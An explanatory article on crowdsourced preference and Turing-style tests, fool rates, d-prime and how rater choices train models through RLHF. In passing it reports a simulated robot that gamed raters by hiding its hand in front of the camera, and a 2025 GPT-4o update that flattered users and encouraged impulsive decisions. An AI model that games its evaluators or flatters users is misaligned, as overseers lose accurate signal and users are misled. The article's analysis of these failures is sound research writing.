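# Crowdsourced preference and indistinguishability tests of generated outputs, and their use as training signal

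## What the tests ask and how the answers reach a model

Developers of systems that generate text, images or speech often have no correct answer to check an output against, so they ask people to judge it. In a pairwise preference test, a person sees two outputs for the same prompt and says which is better. In an indistinguishability test, or Turing-style test, the person tries to say which output is real or human-made. People whose judgements are recorded in either test are called raters, and raters paid by the task or hour through an online platform are called crowdworkers. Companies use the answers to compare systems and to train them, including the models behind ChatGPT, so a small flaw in a test can affect how a product behaves.

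### One prompt, two poems

In February 2025, the chatbots Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from Anthropic, and ChatGPT, from OpenAI, received the same request for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. Nathan Lambert shows the two poems side by side in *Lecture 8* of his course on training models with human feedback. One is in tidy rhymed couplets. The other rhymes only occasionally and includes the old joke about a goldfish's three-second memory. A rater who doesn't know where the poems came from could be asked which is better and which one a person wrote.

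If the rater prefers the couplets, the choice shows only that this person, on this occasion, liked one poem more than the other. It doesn't show whether either poem is good, since a rater can prefer one of two bad poems. It also doesn't show the reason, which might be the rhyme, the cheerfulness or the layout on the screen. Many such choices together give a win rate, the share of comparisons in which raters prefer one system's output to another's. A win rate depends on which system is the opponent and who the raters are. For poems, there may be no firmer measure. Lambert says developers use preferences when no right answer exists, and that people can reliably pick the better of two answers long before they could write it themselves.

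The question about authorship has a right answer, which here is "neither". In a forced choice, where raters must pick one option and can't call a tie, any answer would be wrong. To learn anything, the tester has to pair a human poem with a generated one and measure how often raters take the generated poem for the human one. That share is the fool rate. If it is near one half, either these raters could not tell the two apart under these conditions or they weren't trying, and the number alone can't distinguish these explanations. The fool rate doesn't measure quality either, because clumsiness can make a poem seem human. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, describe such a test as measuring substitutability, which is whether a system can stand in for a person without anyone noticing. They leave open whether it also measures intelligence.

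### Two meanings of "A/B test"

People often call the side-by-side comparison an A/B test, which causes confusion because software companies already used that name for a different kind of experiment. *Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests* (Kohavi and Longbotham, 2023) gives an example from Microsoft's search engine Bing, where a team wanted to let advertisers add links to specific parts of their websites. The team randomly assigned users to the old or new layout, kept each user on the same layout across visits, and compared revenue per user and measures of engagement between the groups. It found that the links were worth tens of millions of dollars a year, without asking any user to compare the layouts or give an opinion of them.

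In a pairwise preference test, the rater sees both outputs and compares them, whereas in a product experiment each user sees one version and an analyst compares the groups afterwards. The experiment needs far more people (Kohavi and Longbotham recommend at least thousands), but it can detect effects that no rater could report after ten seconds with two texts, such as whether users keep coming back. User behaviour also needs interpreting. Kohavi and Longbotham point out that a worse search engine forces people to issue more queries, so a company that measured success by the number of queries would mistake the decline in quality for an improvement.

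AI companies mix the two senses of "A/B test". Lambert uses "A/B testing in production" for a ChatGPT screen that asks one user to choose between two answers, which is a pairwise preference test with an ordinary user as the rater. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes trying a new model on a small number of users before a full release, which is an A/B test in the product sense. Yet the measurements it lists include those users' preferences in side-by-side comparisons, along with their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and their usage patterns. A reader therefore can't tell from the phrase "did well in A/B tests" alone whether anybody compared two answers.

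### Where the tests come from

In 1927 the Chicago psychologist Louis Thurstone described a way to turn judgments that one thing is better than another into numbers. *A Law of Comparative Judgment* considered things like handwriting specimens and children's drawings, whose excellence can't be measured physically. A judge who compares the same two specimens several times will not always give the same answer, and Thurstone used this inconsistency to measure the distance between them. Two specimens are far apart on his scale if one wins 95% of the time and close together if it wins 55% of the time. With enough such percentages he could place every specimen on a single scale, as the Bradley-Terry model of 1952 does for today's preference data. In *The Measurement of Value*, Thurstone called the unit of his scale "frankly subjective" but stressed that the method provides formal checks of internal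 consistency. *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences* applies one such check. It calculates a scale value for each of 21 nationalities from people's choices between pairs of them, then works back from those values to the 210 percentages they imply and compares these with the percentages observed.

Thurstone's conditions still apply. The experimenter must first specify the attribute to be judged, and the basic law allows no "equal" answers. The law also describes one observer who judges each pair many times. Thurstone wrote that it can safely be extended to a group in which everyone judges each pair once, as long as the group is not "split in some curious way" by prejudices for or against particular elements. For example, if half the raters of the goldfish poems love rhymed couplets and half can't stand them, each poem wins about half the time and the scale places them at the same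 level, although no rater thinks they are equally good.

The question about authorship goes back to Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). Turing thought "Can machines think?" too vague to discuss and replaced it with a party game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with an unseen man and an unseen woman and has to say which is which, while the man tries to mislead and the woman tries to help. Then a machine takes the man's place, and Turing asks whether the interrogator goes wrong as often as before. His original baseline was therefore the man's success at pretending, rather than chance. The first of his sample questions is a request for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, which the witness declines, saying he never could write poetry.

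Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes. Jones and Bergen ran five-minute games in which each interrogator talked to one person and one machine at once. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, passed for the human in 73% of its games, so interrogators identified the real person in 27%. ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, passed in 23%, which is some evidence that the interrogators were paying attention. Jones and Bergen call these shares win rates; in the terms used above, they are fool rates. The interrogators could ask whatever they liked, but a rater can't question a finished poem or photograph and so has one less way to detect a machine.

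Both kinds of test need a lot of judgements, and paid online work made them cheap to collect. Jones and Bergen ran a study with 126 psychology students and replicated it with 158 participants recruited through the platform Prolific, which gave them 1,023 games to analyse in total. Preference comparisons can be much faster. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues gave contractors a description of one or two sentences and showed them pairs of video clips one to two seconds long. The contractors took three to five seconds per answer on average, and a whole experiment needed between thirty minutes and five hours of human time.

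The people who supply the judgements can seem more like a small temporary staff than a crowd. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, built OpenAI's InstructGPT models on the judgements of 40 contractors, whom they chose by a screening test and worked with closely. *Structured Like a Language Model* (2022) traces the hiring to two online work platforms, Upwork and Scale AI. The total price can be high even when the price per judgement is low. Lambert puts a typical contract for human data, delivered in several batches, at around $500,000, and says that buyers throw out much of the first batches.

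### From a choice to a changed model

The two goldfish poems could both have come from one model that a company wants to improve. During training, that model is called the policy, the reinforcement learning term for whatever decides an agent's next action. A language model's actions are the words it produces. Because the model chooses its words partly at random, the same prompt can yield two different poems. A rater picks one, and the company stores the prompt, both poems and the choice. It repeats this for thousands of other prompts.

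Those records train another network, the reward model. It takes a prompt and an output and returns a number, and training adjusts it until the outputs that raters chose tend to score higher than the ones they passed over. It can then score poems that no rater has seen. The policy writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores each one, and a training algorithm changes the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Raters can then compare new pairs written by the changed policy, and the cycle can start again. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

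A reward model reduces the amount of human scoring that training requires. A system learning by trial and error may need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, and Christiano and colleagues judged it impractical to have a person score all of it. In one of their tasks, they taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), this took about 900 choices and less than an hour of one person's time, while the robot accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience. InstructGPT applied the same method to text. Ouyang and colleagues used about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 to train the policy against it. The 31,000 had no human labels, so the policy learned from the reward model's predictions of how raters would judge its outputs.

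How often the cycle repeats in practice varies. Christiano and colleagues ran all the parts at once and found that fresh comparisons stopped the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues write that the later steps can be repeated continuously, but most of their comparisons came from earlier models trained to imitate human-written answers, and only some came from policies already trained on reward.

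Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to the full-sized GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues also asked raters who had supplied no training data, and they favoured InstructGPT at about the same rate, so the model had not merely learned the quirks of the particular people who trained it. It may still have learned quirks that most raters share, because training and evaluation both relied on raters' preferences.

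The training also works the same way whatever question the raters answer. If they had answered "which did a person write?", the reward model would have learned to score how human a poem seems, and the policy would have become more human-sounding, whether or not anyone found the poems better.

The details of the tests matter because the policy learns whatever the raters' choices reward, intended or not. If raters pick couplets because the couplets look like they took effort, the reward model is trained only on which poem won, not on the reason, and the policy may start rhyming where nobody wanted rhyme. Ouyang and colleagues say that their procedure fits a model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, and not to "human values" in a wider sense.

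In an early case from the 2017 work, a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the object and the camera instead. Raters watching the clips rewarded this because it looked like a successful grasp from the camera's angle. OpenAI dealt with this by adding thick white lines to the scene so that raters could judge depth, and left the learning algorithm unchanged.

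With a chatbot the fault can be harder to see, and raters may not object to it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. Its training had included a new reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding the flattery in check. Before the launch, some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and launched the update. It finished the rollout on 25 April and began to reverse it on 28 April.

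## Testing whether people can tell generated from real

A fool rate near one half may mean that raters cannot tell generated outputs from real ones, that they are not trying, or that they habitually give the same answer to almost anything. How well a test separates these explanations depends on what raters see, how long they see it and whether they can ask questions.

### One item at a time

The simplest test shows a rater one item and asks whether it is real or generated. Clark, August and colleagues (2021) ran this test for *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They collected 50 stories, 50 local news articles and 50 recipes written by people, then generated 50 more of each kind with OpenAI's GPT-2 and another 50 of each with its much larger GPT-3. Each rater read five short texts of one kind, some by people and some by one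 of the models, and rated each on a four-point scale from "definitely human-written" to "definitely machine-generated". Raters also had to explain their answers, and the team excluded those whose explanations were vague, copied from the text or inconsistent with their ratings. That left 780 raters and 3,900 ratings.

Clark and colleagues then merged the four points into two answers, human and machine. Raters were right 57.9% of the time when the machine was GPT-2 and 49.9% when it was GPT-3; guessing would give 50%. Their explanations suggest that many focused on the wrong features of the text. In a sample of 150 explanations, comments on form (spelling, grammar, style) were nearly twice as common as comments on content. One rater wrote that AI usually has terrible grammar, but raters cited spelling mistakes as evidence for both answers.

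Raters in the GPT-3 experiments answered "human" nearly two thirds of the time, although half the texts were machine-written. They identified only about 36% of the GPT-3 texts, a fool rate of about 64%. That rate alone overstates GPT-3's success, because the overall figures imply that the same raters accepted about 64% of the human texts too.

With single items, then, the fool rate depends both on how well raters can tell the difference and on how readily they answer "human". Psychologists separate the two with a measure called d-prime. Suppose raters call 70% of the fakes fake, and also 40% of the real items. They get 30% of the fakes and 40% of the real items wrong, so with equal numbers of each, the error rate is 35%. Now imagine that every item gives the rater some impression of fakeness. The impressions vary from item to item along a bell curve, fakes give a stronger impression on average,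 and the rater answers "fake" whenever the impression passes a personal threshold. D-prime is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations:

d′ = z(0.70) − z(0.40) ≈ 0.524 + 0.253 ≈ 0.78

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. A d-prime of zero means raters can't tell generated items from real ones. If the same raters became more suspicious, they might call 80% of the fakes and 53% of the real items fake. The fool rate would drop from 30% to 20%, but d-prime would hardly change, because the raters would be no better at telling the two apart. For the GPT-3 texts, d-prime is almost exactly zero.

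A recent test with news shows why researchers need to report the two rates separately. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, asked visitors to a website called JudgeGPT to read news fragments and set one slider between "certainly machine" and "certainly human" and another between fake and legitimate. *Eroding the Truth-Default* (2026), which describes the same website, explains that separate scales show whether people recognise machine text independently of whether they believe it. Loth and colleagues collected 2,318 judgements from 1,054 people on texts from six models. They found no reliable difference between the ratings of human and machine writing, even for small models with about seven billion parameters, and concluded that people can't tell the two apart.

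However, about 98% of the fragments were machine-written, because the team mainly wanted to compare the models with one another. If the judgements were split in the same proportion, only about 46 were of human writing. Loth and colleagues say that the near-chance result also holds for the human texts alone, but a sizeable difference could easily go undetected in 46 judgements. Overall accuracy would not help either, since a participant who always answered "machine" would have been right on 98% of the items. *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), a later paper from the project with 504 participants, does score accuracy, based on which side of the midpoint each slider was on. This treats a participant who barely moved the slider the same as one who pushed it to the end.

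### A real and a generated item side by side

When raters see a real and a generated item together, they can't call both real. In *Colorful Image Colorization*, Zhang, Isola and Efros (2016) used such a test for a program that adds colour to black-and-white photographs. They removed the colour from ordinary photographs, had the program recolour them, and showed crowdworkers the original and the recoloured version for one second each. The crowdworkers then had unlimited time to click on the image with the fake colours. Each session had ten practice pairs with feedback, followed by 40 test pairs without it. Forty people judged each algorithm, and nobody could take part twice.

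The program fooled raters on 32% of the pairs. A perfect program would score 50%, because raters would be choosing between two identical images. To check that raters were paying attention, Zhang and colleagues made one pair in ten very easy by copying the fake colours from an unrelated photograph. Raters caught these 87% of the time and missed 13%. If attentive raters would always catch them, about 26% of all answers were guesses, since half of all guesses are right by luck. The program would then have fooled attentive raters on about 26% of pairs too, not 32%. But some of the copied colours may have looked plausible, so the true share of guesses was probably lower.

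Other researchers soon reused the test with changes. *PixColor* (2017), which describes another colouring program, showed raters the two versions one after the other and asked which had the "true colors". *Real-Time User-Guided Image Colorization with Learned Deep Priors* (2017) warns that its figures may differ on an absolute scale from earlier runs of the same procedure. Fool rates are therefore safest for comparing systems within one run, though even there an average can hide wide variation. In the tests for *Colorization Transformer* (2021), every recoloured version of some photographs fooled more than 60% of raters, while no version of others fooled anyone. For some photographs, the fool rates of the program's best and worst versions differed by 80 percentage points.

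The paired format also makes the task easier, because a pair gives the rater two impressions to compare. Under the model behind d-prime, a rater with a d-prime of 0.78 and no leaning towards either answer would be right on about 65% of single items but 71% of pairs, so these two scores may reflect the same ability. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025) mentions an earlier experiment that used both formats and found higher accuracy with pairs.

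### Timed exposure

In *HYPE*, Zhou, Gordon and colleagues (2019) measured how long people need to see a generated face before they can recognise it as fake. The first image appears for 500 milliseconds, and the rater answers "real" or "fake" and is told whether that was right. Later exposures get shorter after right answers and longer after wrong ones, within limits of 100 and 1,000 milliseconds, until they settle near the shortest time at which the rater still does well. A rapid series of noise patterns follows each image so that the rater can't examine an afterimage. Each rater completes three blocks of 150 images, half of them generated, and the score is the average of the most frequent exposure time in each block.

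With celebrity pictures 64 pixels across, raters needed about 439 milliseconds to recognise images from StyleGAN, the best generator in the test, as generated, and about 364 milliseconds for those from ProGAN. They recognised images from two weaker generators at around 100 milliseconds, the shortest exposure available, so the timed test couldn't rank those two.

An untimed version took ten minutes per rater instead of an hour. To qualify, raters had to correctly sort at least 65% of the real images and 65% of the fakes in a trial set. They then judged 50 real and 50 generated images and earned two cents for every right answer. Zhou and colleagues told all raters that half the images were fake, because Mechanical Turk workers discuss tasks in online forums, and those who learned the proportion there might otherwise have approached the task differently from the rest.

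The score in the untimed version is the share of all images, real and fake, that raters got wrong. For StyleGAN's small celebrity faces it was 50.7%. Raters accepted 62% of the fakes as real, but they also accepted 61% of the real photographs, so d-prime was about zero. For StyleGAN faces from another collection, at 1,024 pixels across, the error rate was 27.6% and d-prime was about 1.2. Raters were near chance only on the small images, probably because they could find more flaws in the sharper ones.

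Generators soon became much better at larger images. In *Seeing is not always believing*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2023) tested 50 people, recruited directly rather than through a crowdwork platform, on photographs and Midjourney V5 images. With no time limit, participants were right 61.3% of the time. They mistook 44% of the generated images for real and 33% of the real photographs for generated, a d-prime of about 0.58. Lu and colleagues had first removed generated images that looked fake at a glance, as someone trying to deceive people would, so participants saw only the more convincing ones, whereas the HYPE raters saw a random sample of each generator's output.

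### A live conversation with a person and a machine

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) gives the full journal account of the live games in their 2025 preprint and adds a longer test. In each game, an interrogator chats with two witnesses, a person and a machine, on a split screen. The interrogator writes first in both conversations and can send one message of up to 300 characters at a time. The machine's replies arrive after a delay that grows with the length of the messages, so that speed doesn't give it away. After five minutes at most, the interrogator has to say which witness is human, how confident they are and why.

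In a two-party test, where the interrogator talks to a single witness, an interrogator who assumes that every witness is human will be fooled by every machine. A three-party test prevents this because the interrogator talks to two witnesses and knows that exactly one is a machine. It also lets the interrogator compare the machine directly with a real person, rather than only with their idea of one.

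Participants played four rounds as interrogator and four as human witness. The fool rates in the student and Prolific samples were:

| Machine | Students | Prolific |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% |

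The persona was a young, introverted person who knew internet culture and used slang. Without it, the models were still told to convince the interrogator that they were human, and were given recent news and background that the human participants would share, such as the psychology courses on offer. But GPT-4.5 without the persona did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either sample. Jones and Bergen argue that the need for a persona doesn't undermine the models' success, because every AI system, including ELIZA, follows some kind of human instruction. Bergen adds in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out what that takes. Each fool rate in the table therefore measures a model together with its prompt.

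The students were harder to fool than the Prolific participants, perhaps because they could ask about things fellow students would know, such as lunch spots on campus. Even so, they judged GPT-4.5 with the persona to be the human, over a classmate, in 69% of games. Interrogators most often made small talk, in 61% of games, and only 12% of games included the questions about knowledge or reasoning that Turing had imagined. Interrogators did best when they typed something bizarre or tried to override the model's instructions. Few did either, so it isn't clear whether these tricks work or whether better interrogators happened to use them.

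The original games had a five-minute limit, and interrogators did somewhat better against LLaMa in the longer ones. Jones and Bergen therefore repeated the experiment with 205 new Prolific participants and a fixed length of 15 minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona. Conversations had a median of 22 messages, nearly three times as many as before. Over 396 games, GPT-5 had a fool rate of 59%, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%. Even with ten more minutes, interrogators could not reliably identify either of the newer models.

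### When a score near one half shows equality

Jones and Bergen count a machine as passing if its fool rate is not significantly below 50%. This rule makes a small test easier to pass. GPT-4.5 without a persona fooled Prolific participants in 32 of 76 games, or 42%, which was not significantly below 50% with so few games. Jones and Bergen recognise the general problem and use ELIZA as a check. ELIZA's low scores show that interrogators could spot a poor machine, but not that they would have noticed a small difference between a good one and a person.

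Suppose 56 of 100 raters pick the machine as the human. The 95% interval for the true rate is about 46% to 66%. Because the interval includes 50%, the result isn't firm evidence of a difference. It doesn't prove equality either, because the interval extends to 66%, at which raters would choose the machine almost twice as often as the person. LLaMa's result in the 15-minute games is similar, at 84 out of 151, with an interval of about 48% to 64%.

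To show equality, researchers have to decide in advance how large a difference they are willing to ignore and then collect enough judgements to rule out anything larger. This is an equivalence test. With a margin of five percentage points on either side of 50%, the number of judgements needed is roughly

n ≈ (1.645 + 1.282)² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 860

The 1.645 limits the risk of wrongly declaring equivalence to 5%. The 1.282 gives an 80% chance of correctly declaring equivalence if the true rate is exactly 50%, and 0.25 is the variance of a fair coin toss. The formula treats judgements as independent, but answers from the same rater or about the same item tend to be similar, so a real study usually needs more judgements than the formula gives.

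Two of the older experiments meet this standard better than the live conversations do. Zhou and colleagues collected 3,000 judgements of the small StyleGAN faces and their real counterparts, and the interval for the error rate, 48.2% to 53.1%, lies well within the margin. Clark and colleagues collected 1,950 ratings in the GPT-3 experiments, which give an interval of roughly 48% to 52% if treated as independent. Both results are good evidence that those raters performed at chance on those items.

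### Whether raters can learn

Clark and colleagues tested whether three kinds of short training could raise raters' accuracy above chance, using 1,170 new raters. One group read advice to look for repetition and factual errors and not to rely on grammar or style. Another practised on three texts and saw the right answer and an explanation after each. A third practised on three pairs of human and machine texts. Accuracy rose from 50% to 52%, 55% and 53% respectively. Only the improvement from practising on single texts was statistically significant, and it wasn't significant for stories, news or recipes separately. The practice did change what raters noticed, since the share of their comments about content doubled.

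Milička and colleagues gave people more practice but no advice. They took passages from a large collection of Czech writing, had GPT-4o continue them, and paired roughly 100 words of each continuation with what the human author had written next. Each of 254 native speakers judged 17 pairs, and a random half learned after every pair whether they had been right. People without this feedback were right 55.4% of the time, and people with it 65.1%. The odds of a right answer rose by about 5% from one pair to the next with feedback, but did not improve without it.

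Participants initially tended to assume, mistakenly, that the text they found easier to read was the human one, and feedback weakened this habit. Without feedback, they made the most errors when they were most confident, and were then right less than half the time. With feedback, high confidence was justified.

Three practice texts may be too few to correct such ideas. It is less clear how far the learning would carry over to other models, because all the generated texts came from one version of GPT-4o, at a setting that makes its output as predictable as possible. In one generated passage, a mushroom expert says he loves mushrooms, then their smell, shape and colours, then how they appear after rain, grow in the forest and hide under leaves. A reader could learn to spot this kind of repetitive listing within a few pairs, but struggle to identify text from a model that doesn't do it.

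### Why studies disagree

Milička and colleagues found that earlier studies differed in almost every respect, so they could only guess why the results varied. Experience may be one reason. In the news study, people who claimed expertise in the subject judged more accurately (a correlation of 0.35). In Lu and colleagues' image test, people who had used AI generators were only 2.7 percentage points more accurate than people who hadn't. Frequent use of chatbots made no consistent difference in either the Czech study or the live conversations, but annotators in a study by Wang and colleagues reached 87.6% accuracy. Perhaps people don't find out from using AI when they have mistaken its work for a person's, which would fit with the Czech participants improving once somebody told them.

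Accuracy also varies by genre. Lu and colleagues' participants were right on 67.5% of pictures of groups of people but on only 50.8% of pictures of objects, which is no better than guessing. In Clark and colleagues' study, accuracy fell most for stories when GPT-3 replaced GPT-2, possibly because raters didn't think a machine could be creative. Language may also matter. Milička and colleagues cite a comparison in which German speakers were less likely than Americans to take generated text for human. The explanation given there is that models have less German to learn from.

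More time or more text can help people tell generated from real, but only if there are more clues to find. *Can Large Language Models Simulate Spoken Human Conversations?* compares four-turn snippets with 400-word excerpts because repetitive turn-taking might show only over a longer stretch. Long sessions can also tire people. Loth and colleagues report that accuracy falls after about 30 items, but with 2,318 judgements from 1,054 participants, at most 42 people can have judged more than 30 items each.

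The prompt and the selection of outputs can matter as much as the choice of model. The persona doubled how often GPT-4.5 passed as human, from 36% to 73% across the two samples. Clark and colleagues gave GPT-3 three human texts to imitate, and Lu and colleagues discarded poor images. People would probably have detected the same models' outputs more easily if the researchers had given the models less help or kept every output.

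Finally, raters' judgments depend on how many fakes they expect to see. Someone who expects very few needs a strong reason to call an item fake and will miss many. The HYPE raters knew that half their images were fake, as does anyone who judges pairs of one real and one fake item. Loth and colleagues' participants had no way to know that nearly everything they read came from a machine. Because of such differences in expectation, two studies can report different fool rates even if their raters are equally good at spotting fakes.

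### What a fool rate above one half means

In a one-item test, a fool rate above 50% may mean very little. The 64% for GPT-3 came from raters who labeled most items "human", so it should be compared with the share of real items that the same raters accepted as real, not with 50%.

In a paired or three-party test, raters can't call everything human, so if they pick the generated item as real reliably more than 50% of the time, they find it more convincing than the real one. Zhang and colleagues found this for some individual photographs. Often the original had poor colour balance or unusual colours, and the program had replaced them with more typical ones. Raters had never seen the scene, so they chose the version closer to what they expected.

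Jones and Bergen explain GPT-4.5's 73% in a similar way. Interrogators compare each witness with their own ideas of a person and an AI, and both ideas may be wrong. Some chose ELIZA as the human because it was sarcastic or rude, which they didn't expect from an AI. The human witnesses weren't told to play an introverted 19-year-old, as GPT-4.5 was, and Jones and Bergen suggest that they might have matched the model if they had been. The same model could score differently as people learn what current models sound like.

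A rate of 73% is also not evidence that the machine and the people were indistinguishable. If interrogators had noticed no difference between the machine's conversations and the people's, the rate would have been close to 50%. Jones and Bergen reply that people differ in this way too, since one of two human witnesses might regularly seem more human than the other. That is a fair defence of calling the result a pass. Still, reversing every verdict in the GPT-4.5 games would have correctly identified the machine 73% of the time, so the conversations did contain usable clues, and most interrogators drew the wrong conclusion from them.

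## Why the better output and the more human output can differ

Rudeness helped the chatbot ELIZA pass for a person in some of Jones and Bergen's live conversations, but it didn't make ELIZA better to talk to. Conversely, a tidy and complete answer can be better but look like a machine's work. Raters may therefore prefer an output, take it for human, do both, or do neither.

### One study with all four outcomes

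In *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) asked the same raters which of two answers looked more like a real user's work and which they would rather like or endorse. The researchers took questions from Zhihu, Quora and Reddit and paired an answer posted by a real user with one written by a language model. The raters were 100 university students who regularly used such sites. They saw the two answers side by side in random order and did not know which was generated. All 100 judged all 400 pairs, and the researchers counted the majority's choice on each question.

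Some generated answers came from a plain prompt, and others from a prompt that included a real answer as an example. For the rest, a program found passages that spelled out their reasoning at needless length and had a model rewrite them. Zhang and colleagues had noticed that models add claims, evidence and step-by-step explanation when asked for a more popular answer, whereas popularity on the real sites was more closely associated with emotion and memorable phrasing.

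The published percentages imply the following numbers of pairs:

| Generated answer | Preferred and taken for human | Preferred only | Taken for human only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 7 | 74 | 2 | 51 |
| Prompt with a real example | 29 | 56 | 5 | 44 |
| Revised | 36 | 53 | 5 | 38 |

The revised answers won 67.4% of the preference judgements, although the majority thought the real answer more human in about 69% of the same pairs. All four outcomes occur, but few answers seemed human without also being preferred. Raters preferred generated answers more often when they took them for human (86% across the three rows), but they still preferred most of the others (58%).

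Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the answer to one question may have influenced the answer to the other, because both were on the same page. The margins of error also overlap, so the study doesn't establish that raters liked the revised answers more than the other generated ones. The real answers included unpopular ones, so some of the generated answers may have been compared with weak ones.

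A generated text can be rated above a human one because the human text is poorly written. *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence* reports quality ratings for ten pairs of human and generated texts. Ratings did not differ for six pairs, were higher for the human text in one, and were higher for the generated text in three. In those three pairs, the human text was informal, with typos and unfinished sentences.

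### Readers who can tell the difference

People who are good at spotting machine text don't necessarily dislike it. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) wanted to find the upper limit of human accuracy. Their 19 annotators correctly identified the source of texts 87.6% of the time, across 16 datasets in nine languages and nine subject areas. This shows what accuracy is possible, but the sample is too small to show how a typical reader would do. The human and machine texts differed mainly in concreteness, cultural nuance and variety. The annotators did not always prefer the human text, particularly when they couldn't clearly identify its source.

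Wang and colleagues also explained these differences to the models in the prompt, which partly closed the gaps in more than half of the cases. A developer can therefore make text more human-like, but readers won't necessarily like it more.

*A moral Turing test* (2026) found a similar separation when the second question was about agreement instead. Participants read justifications for moral and non-moral choices, guessed whether a person or a language model had written each one, and said whether they agreed with it. They identified the source more often than chance, though less than 75% of the time, but overall they did not agree with one source more than the other.

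### Readers who misread the difference

In 2024 Brian Porter and Edouard Machery asked people to tell generated poems from human ones. Participants were right only 46.6% of the time, according to *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?* by the newsletter writer Max Read. Like the interrogators who talked to GPT-4.5, they noticed a difference but misread it. Porter and Machery argue that non-experts like generated poems because they are simpler and easier to understand, and mistake the complexity of human poems for a machine's incoherence. Smithsonian Magazine reports that one participant objected to lines by T. S. Eliot because they made no sense and didn't seem to come from someone with feelings. The Czech readers in Milička and colleagues' experiment made the same mistake at first.

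A 2026 New York Times quiz showed readers human and AI passages side by side and asked which they preferred. Read sees the result as another example of a known pattern, in which people modestly prefer the AI version in blind comparisons, but he also calls the quiz a "deeply defective experiment". One defect is that the participants selected themselves. People who enjoy guessing about AI are more likely to take such a quiz, and some will have seen other people's results first. More answers would reduce random error but wouldn't make the participants more typical of readers in general. A short passage also can't show whether a writer can sustain a story.

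A smaller test by the fantasy author Lawrence (2025) has the same weakness, and he says it wasn't rigorous. Visitors to his blog read very short fantasy stories, some by published authors and some by ChatGPT. They guessed the source no better than chance and rated the AI stories higher on average. One of these authors also took the test, got four of five guesses wrong and picked two AI stories as the best.

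Read thinks such preference votes may be guesses about the source. He suggests that readers want to prefer human writing, so they decide which text sounds human and then call that one better. If he is right, readers preferred the poems because they thought humans wrote them, and a preference test mostly measures what people believe about how AI writes.

Zhang and colleagues' results count against the strong version of this idea, that raters simply choose whichever answer seems more human. The majority judged the plain-prompt answers less human in 93% of pairs but preferred them in 60%. The gap between 86% and 58% in the same study fits a weaker version, in which a guess about the source influences some choices. It also fits a simpler explanation, that a well-written answer both pleases people and seems human. To separate these two explanations, experimenters have to change what readers believe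 about the source without changing the text.

### What a label does to the same text

Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024), in *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, did this with workers on Mechanical Turk. Each worker compared a human text with one by GPT-4o, Claude 2 or a small Llama model. The texts were introductions to Wikipedia articles, summaries of news stories or persuasive paragraphs, and the question suited the task, such as which paragraph was more readable. One group saw no labels, another saw the true labels "Human Generated" and "AI Generated", and a third saw the same labels swapped. Three workers judged each pair, and the experiments produced 16,200 judgements in all. These are the shares that preferred the text a person had really written:

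| Task | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | 48.8% | 64.8% | 31.6% |
| Summaries | 45.0% | 60.8% | 23.5% |
| Persuasion | 48.9% | 63.7% | 31.6% |

Without labels, the result was never more than five percentage points from an even split. Swapping the labels moved it by 32 to 37 points, so the label mattered far more than who had written the text. (The "over 30%" in the paper's abstract is a relative increase. From no labels to true labels, the rise is 15 or 16 points.)

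The group without labels also had to guess which text was human before saying which they preferred. For the summaries, they guessed correctly 57% of the time but preferred the machine's 55% of the time, which is another sign that preference doesn't simply follow the guess.

Researchers at Michigan, Wharton and New York University found a smaller effect when people rated one text at a time. Participants read writing by ChatGPT, and some learned that AI had been involved while others believed a person had written it. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* covers 16 experiments with 27,491 participants. Disclosure lowered ratings by an average of 6.2%, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. Changing the story's perspective, making the AI seem more human or presenting the work as a collaboration did not reliably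 reduce the penalty. Readers seemed to rate the writing lower because they thought it less authentic. *Art-ificial Intelligence*, an early paper by the same team (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2023), reported no meaningful effect, so a single small study could easily miss a penalty of this size.

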